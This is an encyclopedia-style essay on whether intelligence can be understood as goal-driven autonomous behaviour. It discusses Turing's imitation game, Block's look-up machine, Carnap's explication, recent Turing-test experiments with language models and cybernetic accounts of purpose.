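# Intelligence as Goal-Driven Autonomous Behaviour, and the Turing-Style Argument for It

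## The claim and the words it uses

Intelligence as goal-driven autonomous behaviour is an approach to studying intelligence in people, animals and machines. Researchers who take this approach look at whether a system keeps acting towards its goals as circumstances change, without somebody directing each step. They leave aside what the system is made of and whether it has a mind. They often argue in the manner of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The main objection is that intelligence is more general than action, since a system might understand, predict or answer well while pursuing no goal of its own.

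The idea is well established in artificial intelligence (AI). *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) collects several such definitions. James Albus defined intelligence as the ability to choose actions that raise the probability of achieving goals in an uncertain environment. Ben Goertzel defined it as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and Ray Kurzweil as using limited resources optimally to achieve goals.

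### Three cases

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room gets too cold and off again when the room is warm enough.

An oracle is a system that answers questions accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. Suppose it can answer on any subject, from kidney disease to contract law.

A delivery robot carries parcels across a town. When roadworks block a street, it finds another route. To keep itself running, it has to stay clear of cars and get back to a charger before its battery runs out.

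Probably few people would call the thermostat intelligent, and most would give the robot some credit. The oracle is harder to judge, partly because the word "intelligent" covers several features that usually occur together in humans but can occur separately in machines. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, found four that recur in definitions across psychology, animal research and AI: generality (behaving appropriately in many different tasks), flexibility (adjusting to changed or uncertain circumstances), goal-directedness, and adaptivity (learning from past dealings with the world). The thermostat has goal-directedness and almost none of the others. The oracle is extremely general, and adaptive too if it learns from earlier exchanges, but it is hard to say what its goal is. The robot has some of all four within a narrow range of tasks.

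Disagreement about whether the thermostat is intelligent is mostly about degree. One can say that nearly every system is intelligent to some extent, the thermostat very slightly, or one can reserve the word for systems above some threshold of generality and flexibility. Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold, arguing that calling very simple systems slightly intelligent adds little to calling them cognitive.

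The oracle divides people in a different way. People who think of intelligence as knowing and understanding will rank it above the robot, while those who think of it as getting things done may see the oracle as only a very good reference book. Tests of agency do not help much here. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems that act, describes a test of intentionality by Chiappetta and Mahari whose scales give the lowest score to behaviour that is "purely reactive" or "fully prompt-dependent". The oracle would score zero for prompt-dependence however good its answers were, and the thermostat would also score zero on the scale for purpose, yet hardly anyone would call the two equally intelligent. Defenders of the claim therefore have to show why a lack of agency should count against the oracle's intelligence at all.

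### Behaviour, goals and autonomy

Behaviour is whatever a system does that others can observe, such as moving, speaking, printing text or switching on a heater. A goal is a state that a system's behaviour tends to bring about or maintain, and that the behaviour can succeed or fail at achieving. Behaviour is goal-driven when it changes with circumstances in ways that help achieve a goal.

By these definitions the thermostat has a goal, since it keeps the room near a certain temperature and can fail to do so. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require wanting anything. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces this notion to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who described systems that sense a gap between the present state and a target state and act to reduce it.

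The robot has two kinds of goals, which the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) calls invariant and transient in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. A system must respect an invariant goal at all times, whereas it can reach a transient goal and then set it aside. Never hitting anything is an invariant goal. Reaching an address and charging the battery to 80% are transient goals. The robot needs both kinds, because it could respect every invariant goal by sitting on its charger all day without delivering any parcels.

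Someone else chose the robot's delivery addresses, just as someone else set the thermostat's temperature. These are assigned goals, meaning goals that a designer or user gave the system rather than goals it formed itself. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts, chooses its subgoals, sets its goals or maintains itself without outside direction. A system can be autonomous in some of these respects but not others. The thermostat acts without supervision but chooses nothing. The robot chooses subgoals, such as which street to take, and maintains itself by deciding when to recharge, but the delivery company sets its goals.

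*Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) quotes the Oxford Learner's Dictionary, which defines intelligence as "the ability to learn, understand, and think logically about things". This definition mentions neither goals nor action, so anyone who explains intelligence through goals is not reporting the word's ordinary meaning.

### Definitions, criteria and working models

A definition fixes what a word means. A criterion is evidence that the word applies. A working model is a simplified account that people use because it guides research well, without claiming that it captures everything the word means.

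Chemistry has a definition, a criterion and a working model for the word "acid". On one standard definition, an acid is a substance that gives up protons. Turning litmus paper red is a criterion, because it is good evidence of acidity but isn't what makes a substance an acid. It is an operational criterion because it refers to the result of a procedure that others can carry out. A chemist who works only in water can use a working model in which an acid is whatever releases hydrogen ions into the water. This model makes calculations easy but ignores what happens in other solvents, which is acceptable in a working model but would be a fault in a definition.

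Necessary conditions also differ from sufficient ones. A necessary condition is one that must be met. A square must have four sides, though many four-sided figures are not squares. A sufficient condition is enough by itself. Being a square is enough to make a figure a rectangle, though some rectangles are not squares.

Turing offered success in the imitation game only as a sufficient condition for thinking. He granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and could therefore lose the game, so, as Sifakis says, failing the test proves nothing.

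It is easy to mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) starts from five established definitions of intelligence and argues that having four properties (motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes, and learning from experience) is sufficient to satisfy them all. The paper then concludes that grounding (roughly, a connection between a system's internal states and the world they concern) is necessary for intelligence. That conclusion requires two further premises, that every property on the list except prediction depends on grounding and that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. It also requires ruling out that properties not on the list could make a system intelligent without grounding. An oracle, moreover, might have every listed property except motivation, and showing that all four are sufficient does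 not settle whether those three would be.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who connect intelligence with goal-driven autonomous behaviour may mean any of the following:

1. Intelligence is nothing but goal-driven autonomous behaviour.
2. Goal-driven autonomous behaviour, if it is flexible enough, suffices for calling a system intelligent.
3. Goal-driven autonomous behaviour is the most fruitful working model of intelligence for research.

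Claim 1 is a definition, and it is the most open to refutation because a single intelligent system without goals would be a counterexample. A defender therefore has to deny either that the oracle is intelligent or that it lacks a goal. Answering accurately might be its goal, since its answers can succeed or fail, but it does nothing to pursue that goal between questions. The thermostat poses the opposite problem. It is goal-driven and acts unsupervised, so a defender must either accept that it is slightly intelligent or add flexibility as a requirement.

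The oracle does not refute claim 2, because a sufficient condition leaves room for other ways of being intelligent. A system that pursues goals flexibly and on its own but is not intelligent would refute it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a possible example, a machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table of sensible replies to all possible inputs. Its behaviour would match a person's, but Block thought it obvious that the machine would have no intelligence. Coelho Mollo answers that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a contrived exception does not harm his own behavioural account because it is "neither definitional nor criterial". A defender of claim 2 cannot use the second reply, because claim 2 is a criterion, but can use the first, provided that claim 2 covers only systems that somebody could actually build.

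No single case can refute claim 3, because a working model may misdescribe some cases and still be the best one to work with. Claim 3 could therefore be right even if claim 1 is wrong. It fails if research based on it produces no useful results, or if a rival model does better. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) repeats an example of the first kind of failure from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Psychologists defined a quantity by an exact description of tests and expected to find laws connecting it with other quantities, but they found none and eventually gave up the concept.

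### How one model can be better than another

Carnap's account of explication, which he set out most fully in 1950, explains why claim 3 is not a matter of taste, even if it is neither a report of ordinary usage nor a discovery about what intelligence really is. To explicate a vague concept is to replace it with a more exact one for some purpose. Carnap called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum.

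The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives "planet" as a simple example. Astronomers kept finding bodies similar to the known planets and had no agreed rule for what to call them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This rule excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. One can sensibly ask whether the rule serves astronomers better than having no agreed rule, but it would be odd to ask whether it is true. In a passage that Chen quotes, Carnap held that for such problems "the question whether the solution is right or wrong makes no good sense", and that people should ask which proposal is more satisfactory.

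Carnap named four requirements for a satisfactory explicatum, the concept that replaces an old one: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The new concept can give up some similarity to do better on the other three. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful. But the new concept must work in most of the cases where people used the old one.

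Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applies these requirements to intelligence. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes current usage, from a working definition, which prescribes a usage for research. To meet the similarity requirement, a working definition must fit a normal human being without depending on traits that only humans have, and it must not be so broad that an ordinary sorting program qualifies. To be exact, it must draw a boundary without using words such as "mind" or "thinking", which are no clearer than "intelligence". A fruitful definition lets a researcher determine which features of human intelligence to reproduce in a machine and which to ignore. A simple one picks out a few essential features from which others follow.

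The goal-driven model fits people and delivery robots well but the oracle badly. One such exception is acceptable, but the model would fail on similarity if it also had to exclude much of what people call intelligence, such as understanding a proof or seeing the point of a story. Its exactness depends on whether observers can agree about which systems have goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to infer goals from a system's behaviour and to find them in its internal states, and reports conceptual and technical problems with formalising goals at all. The model looks strongest on fruitfulness, at least for people who build things. Sifakis argues that a system able to predict what will happen still lacks a way to decide what it should do, so a designer who starts from goals knows at once that prediction is only part of the job.

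Wang admits that the requirements conflict and that researchers weigh them subjectively, though he denies that this makes all definitions equally good. Researchers have indeed reached different definitions. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen, working from the same four requirements but looking for a fair way to compare people with machines, defines it as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, proposes a larger role for success at tasks, partly because that is closer to how people speak of animals and human experts. A defender of claim 3 therefore needs to say what a definition should be fruitful for, and an engineer and a psychologist may answer differently.

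The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication on more basic grounds. He wrote that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one is to "change the subject" rather than solve the original problem. Somebody who wonders whether the oracle is intelligent learns little from hearing that "intelligent" will now mean "good at pursuing goals". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap replied that many such problems are products of vague language and disappear when the language improves. His reply is convincing for some problems but less so for the oracle, because the question of whether it is intelligent seems clear enough to most people who ask it.

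In his work on probability, Carnap concluded that people used the word for two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" might also have two senses, one for working out what is true and another for getting things done. The goal-driven model could then be a good explication of the second sense but would not address the first, and two people arguing over the oracle could both be right.

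## Turing's method: replacing a question with a test

Two people who use "intelligent" in different senses can argue forever about whether the oracle is intelligent. Turing faced a similar dispute over the word "think", and he avoided it by describing something people could observe. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions came from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. He replaced the question with one he considered closely related and much less ambiguous, rather than offering better definitions.

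Turing replaced the question with an experiment. He did not try to make the word "think" more precise, as an explication in Carnap's sense would. He expected its use to change anyway, so that by the end of the twentieth century people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted.

### The imitation game

In the first version of the game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator has to work out from their typewritten answers which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's place, and his new question was whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as before.

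Later in the paper the machine plays against a man, and most people now know the game as a contest in which a human and a machine both claim to be human. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, describes a disagreement about how the two versions are related. Susan Sterrett thinks they are separate tests, while Diane Proudfoot thinks the game between the man and the woman only sets the pass mark for the machine. Pantsar prefers the earlier version because the man and the machine both have to pretend to be something they are not, whereas in the familiar version only the machine does.

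Neither version has a fixed pass mark. The figures often quoted as Turing's pass mark come from his prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He could have been wrong about the date and still have proposed a good test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the length and the number of exchanges as settings an experimenter can adjust.

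The players type because Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. It would be unfair, he wrote, to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, a player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. The player's answer, 105,621, is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

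The interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", a restriction that gets less attention than it deserves. Players may boast about their strength or heroism as much as they like, and they only have to talk well about doing things.

Turing considered the objection that the game is too hard on machines. He noted that a man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and he admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person. He called the objection very strong and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does manage to play well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. An interrogator could expose it by asking whether it was a machine.

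### Why Turing thought behaviour was enough

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, each of us could be sure only of our own thinking. People avoid this conclusion by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks", as Turing called it. He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought we could decide whether a machine can think without first solving the mystery.

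Turing pointed out that examiners already play a version of the game in oral examinations, when they try to find out whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it by heart. He imagined an examiner questioning the author of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not answer these questions. If a machine could keep up such answers, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss it as an "easy contrivance".

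### The pattern of the argument

Without the details of the game, Turing's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People dispute what a word means, and a survey of how they use it will not settle the dispute.
2. They nevertheless apply the word to one another with confidence, on evidence that anyone can observe.
3. A procedure can collect evidence of that kind fairly, hiding whatever ought not to count.
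4. The result of the procedure may therefore stand in for the original question.

These four lines don't mention conversation. Somebody could replace "thinks" with "is intelligent" and choose a different kind of observable evidence, such as what a system does when it has a job to finish, as defenders of the goal-driven model do. The pattern could therefore be sound even if the imitation game is a poor use of it.

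Premise 2 is hard to deny, but it covers much more than talk. We credit people with thought when they repair a bicycle or find their way around an unfamiliar town, and we credit small children and animals with some intelligence even though they can't discuss sonnets.

Most of the difficulty is in premise 3, because hiding a feature is fair only if the feature is irrelevant. The race against the aeroplane makes it plausible that speed and strength are irrelevant to thinking. It doesn't show that the ability to plan a route, or to notice that a plan has failed and try something else, is irrelevant. Turing's rule against practical demonstrations excludes these abilities along with the beauty contests, and people who connect intelligence with action will say that it excludes some of the best evidence.

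The argument also needs an assumption that Turing left unstated, that evidence good enough for people is good enough for machines. When I conclude from a stranger's conversation that she can think, I already know that she has a brain and an upbringing broadly like mine, whereas with a machine I have the conversation without that background.

### What a pass would mean

Philosophers have read "stand in for" in several ways. On the strictest reading, the game is an operational definition, so being intelligent is simply passing it. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objected that this treats a measuring instrument as infallible. On that reading, it would make no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some extraneous reason, yet those are reasonable questions about any test. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*,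 compares passing to speaking English, which shows that somebody has the human faculty of language but isn't necessary for having it, since speakers of other languages have it too. Turing's concession about machines that think differently also fits badly with this reading.

In 1976 the philosopher James Moor proposed a weaker reading, in which passing the test is inductive evidence that a machine thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar account, in which Turing claimed that if something can hold such a conversation, we have good grounds to suppose that it has intelligence of the kind we have. Experimenters can strengthen this evidence with longer conversations and more judges, as in any other science. But if passing only makes intelligence probable, whatever else people know about the machine must be weighed too, including what the game hides from the interrogator.

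Proudfoot offers another reading of the game. As Pantsar reports, she asks why Turing would base his criterion on deceiving a judge if he only wanted to test behaviour, when he could have given the machine a series of tasks. She answers that intelligence is response-dependent, meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it. Being funny is probably like this, since it is hard to see how a joke could be funny if nobody were ever disposed to laugh at it.

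It is less clear that intelligence depends on people's responses in the way that being funny does. Block thought it silly to tie the nature of thought so closely to human judgement, because people are easy to fool. His example was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It picks out key words and turns them into questions, so that a remark about one's father produces a request to say more about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A defender of response-dependence can reply that only the responses of suitable judges in suitable conditions count. Turing did say, in a 1952 radio interview, that the judges should not be experts about machines. But on that view a machine could stop being intelligent without changing, merely because ordinary people had learnt what to look for.

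### The machine that looks everything up

Block wanted to show that Turing's test has a deeper problem than gullible judges, so he removed the judge. He supposed that somebody had found a satisfactory definition of a "sensible" reply, and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" because an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might have reasons to act stupid. This was the best behavioural account he could construct, and he intended his look-up machine as a counterexample to it.

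If a conversation lasts an hour, it can contain only so many keystrokes, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Suppose programmers write down and store every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. The machine is like Turing's recording of the sonnet, with another recording ready for every possible follow-up. Its replies are as good as a person's, but it only matches strings of characters, and whatever intelligence went into the replies belonged to the programmers.

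Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. The doctrine excludes a machine that looks up every answer, but it allows many other kinds of processing, including kinds unlike the human brain's. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, and psychologists then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

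Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and a rough calculation supports this. A remark of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and spaces, can take 27<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Most of these remarks are gibberish, but a person can respond to gibberish, so the table needs entries for it too. Any real machine must therefore use a method that needs less storage than retrieving stored conversations, and a pass might still be good evidence that it does something intelligent.

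This reply fails as a defence of the operational definition, because a definition has to give the right answer about imaginary cases too. It is a much better defence of the inductive reading, which treats passing the test as evidence of intelligence. Doctors can rely on a blood test even if a chemist could describe an impossible substance that would cause a false result.

In February 2026, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the reply from size in comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post about a *Nature* article in which Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues credit current AI systems with general intelligence. He wrote that the size of the table does not matter because the example makes a conceptual point. Once we grant that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large such a system has to be. He added that large language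 models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, prove that it need not be larger than the universe. That last step assumes that language models are not intelligent, so it will not persuade anyone who disagrees with him.

Maudlin's other argument is better, and it doesn't depend on the table. When we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, so we should use everything we know, including how the system came to produce it. He compares this with judging fruit in a grocer's shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation apples. Similarly, it matters whether an answer came from an unaided person, a person with a phone, or a computer that engineers built. Maudlin doesn't think this is prejudice against machines, and he says he would find the inference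 more plausible for a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

This is a serious problem for Turing's unstated assumption. The interrogator doesn't know which player is the machine, but everyone who reads the result does, and they have no good reason to ignore what they know about how it works. That knowledge may also count in the machine's favour. If engineers looked inside a chess program and found it comparing the consequences of different moves, that would be a reason to consider it more intelligent than a lookup table.

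Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter replying to the same *Nature* article, goes further. He argues that a language model's known mechanism, statistical optimisation to predict the next token (roughly, the next piece of text), is enough to explain its behaviour without supposing any intelligence. He adds that we have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour. I doubt that this argument works as it stands. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people say by the activity of nerve cells, few of us would conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. So knowing how a system works is not, by itself, a reason to deny that it is intelligent. We have such a reason for the look-up table because we know that it only retrieves answers.

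John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, resembles Block's machine but challenges every program, whereas Block objected only to the wrong kind of processing. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for manipulating the characters to produce answers that a native speaker would find perfectly good. Since the man understands nothing, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle's argument is a limited objection to a behavioural account of intelligence, because a defender can grant that the room lacks conscious understanding and still ask how intelligently it behaves. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, argue against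 both philosophers that dismissing a pass as surface mimicry underrates how much competence fluent conversation takes.

### What happened when machines passed

For decades the argument was about hypothetical machines. The programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the imitation game, were easy to detect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) tried a two-party version of the game, in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans and 22% for ELIZA.

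The two-party version is easier for a machine because the judge has no human to compare it with. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, restored the human competitor. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

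All the language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some received little beyond this instruction and some background information. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA took part as a check that interrogators were paying attention. In a later experiment with 205 people from Prolific, every game lasted fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human, so guessing would produce 50%.

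| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

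With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it played against, and tripling the time did not bring the newer model below chance. Turing's prediction was less demanding. He expected interrogators to be right no more than 70% of the time, and even without a persona, GPT-4.5 was correctly identified in only 64% of games.

It is much less clear what the systems showed by passing. ELIZA and GPT-4o scored about the same, although ELIZA is a set of key-word tricks and GPT-4o can write working computer programs. No plausible measure of intelligence would rate them as equals. GPT-4o's low score illustrates how little failing the test proves. ELIZA's score partly reflects interrogators' expectations, since some judged it human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

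Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked the sort of questions Turing had in mind, which test knowledge or reasoning, in only 12%. Ignorance was a good sign that a player was human, and verdicts that mentioned a player's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Kabbach had argued that the game targets average human behaviour, mistakes included, and that models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass because their makers aim for exceptional performance. A page of instructions about slang and shyness seems to have been enough to remove that obstacle. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. More exactly, it tests how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which would explain how a machine could beat real humans.

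The results are a problem for the response-dependent reading. LLaMa with a persona won 65% of its games against Prolific users and 45% against the students, who may have had an advantage because they shared a campus with the human players. If intelligence depended on the judges' responses, the same model would have been more intelligent when judged by Prolific users than when judged by students. Specifying the right judges would avoid this, but it is hard to say who they are without already having a view about which players are intelligent.

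Segersven and Henttonen repeated the test in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The sample is small, and by my rough calculation it can't rule out that judges like these would be right about two times in three. Judges who relied on linguistic cues did worst, often because they took colloquial Finnish for proof of a human author. The paper also cites a 2025 test by Temtsin and colleagues with different results. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

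### A pass by a system that only replies

In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the interrogator opened every conversation and players could send only one message at a time, so the models never had to begin anything. They pursued an assigned goal, convincing the interrogator that they were human, in the thin sense in which a thermostat pursues a goal, by adjusting their replies to the questions. With the persona prompt, people also chose the means by telling the model what sort of person to imitate. This raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%, though the goal stayed the same. Bergen concluded, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps not as good at working out how to do so.

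That weakness may already be out of date. Instead of writing a persona themselves, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction about the length of answers. With that prompt, the model passed. The languages, judges and rules differed too much for a direct comparison with the American results, but the model did choose some of its own means to the goal. It did so because the researchers asked it to, and afterwards it went back to answering questions.

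These results are a problem for anyone who relies on Turing's authority to defend the goal-driven model. Turing offered his game as a sufficient condition for thinking, and systems that only reply have now met it, at least in conversations of five or fifteen minutes. The defender could accept that these systems think and give up the claim that intelligence is nothing but goal-driven autonomous behaviour. Or the defender could say that the game measures humanlikeness and is not a good test of intelligence. The second answer seems to me better supported, given how ELIZA and GPT-4o scored, but it means that Turing's game gives us no reason to trust a new test, which would have to meet premise 3 independently.

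The imitation game also could not usefully compare the delivery robot with the oracle. The robot could not answer the first question, and the oracle, asked whether it was a machine, would accurately say yes. Both would lose for reasons unrelated to how well the robot delivers parcels or how much the oracle knows about kidney disease. Pantsar proposes to improve the game by placing the AI in an existing community whose members don't know that they are judging it, but they would still be judging whether it seemed human. To assess the robot, one would have to lift Turing's ban on practical demonstrations and give it a task.

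## Goal-driven behaviour

The arrival of a parcel doesn't show that the robot assigned to deliver it was pursuing the delivery, since a parcel that falls into a river may also wash up at the right house. Anyone who judges a system by what it does with a task needs a way to tell whether it pursued the goal or reached it by chance.

### Fixed ends and varied means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James explained the difference with iron filings and Romeo. Filings near a magnet fly straight to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way past. The filings have a fixed path, which leads to the magnet only by luck, while Romeo has a fixed end and can change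 his path as often as he needs to.

With no card blocking the filings and no wall blocking Romeo, they behave alike, so an observer can't distinguish them by watching one successful trip. The observer has to change the conditions and see what stays the same. James wrote that new conditions bring a new result for inanimate things, while an intelligent agent does something different to reach the same result. He concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is the mark of mind, and he used this criterion to decide which kinds of action his book would cover.

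James knew that a useful result is not enough to show that behaviour is goal-driven. Digestion is useful to an animal, but most people attribute it to automatic mechanism. Physiologists of his time therefore damaged the mechanism to see whether the result still occurred. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would not do this. If irritating the skin simply set off the right leg, as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun, then removing the foot would leave the stump waving uselessly, as sometimes happened, but it would not make the left leg move.

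James reported this argument without endorsing it. The frog is a difficult case for his criterion because it has no brain yet reaches a fixed end by varied means.

### Purpose without a mind

James also described the German philosopher Otto Liebmann's argument that a clock could never notice it was running slow and try to correct itself. By the 1940s engineers had many machines that corrected their own errors. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used such machines to show that scientists could study purpose without asking what a system is made of or how it works inside. It defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and classified behaviour with four questions, asked in order. Each question after the first in the table applies only to behaviour that received a "yes" in the row above.

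| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing itself supply the energy? | Active: a frog swimming | Passive: a stone that somebody has thrown |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal adjust the behaviour along the way? | With feedback: the torpedo | Without feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
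| Does the system anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

A goal, in this scheme, is a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock has no goal, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun has no goal either, since one can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a goal, because the seeking is part of how it operates.

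This feedback is negative, meaning that the distance between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. A snake's strike is purposeful but too fast for such control, because no signal from its eyes could reach its muscles in time to change the movement. Yet the paper also asserts that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, attributes this apparent contradiction to a shift in the meaning of "feedback". A signal from the goal starts every purposeful action, but only some actions continue to respond to such signals once under way.

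Goal-driven behaviour can require different orders of prediction. A cat chasing a mouse uses first-order prediction, because it has to predict only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that rats and dogs can manage only low orders, whereas humans may be capable of quite high ones.

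The scheme soon proved useful in medicine, where describing patients and machines in the same terms led to a hypothesis that physiologists could test. A machine that follows a moving light may turn too far, correct too strongly, and swing more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. According to Nahas, Wiener asked Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any patients did the same. Rosenblueth replied at once that patients with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, often did. Such a patient is steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more until the water spills. The 1943 paper therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

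### Too many goals, and goals that don't exist

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions excluded almost nothing. He pointed out that a perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if others moved around it, since its position relative to them would change. The 1943 paper didn't define "correlation", which ordinarily covers any mutual relation between two things. A stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a tree has reached a final condition in a definite relation to another object. Somebody could interpret the stone as having aimed at the tree, and the definition requires only that behaviour "may be interpreted" in this way. The stone would then have a goal, so finding that a robot has one in the same sense means very little.

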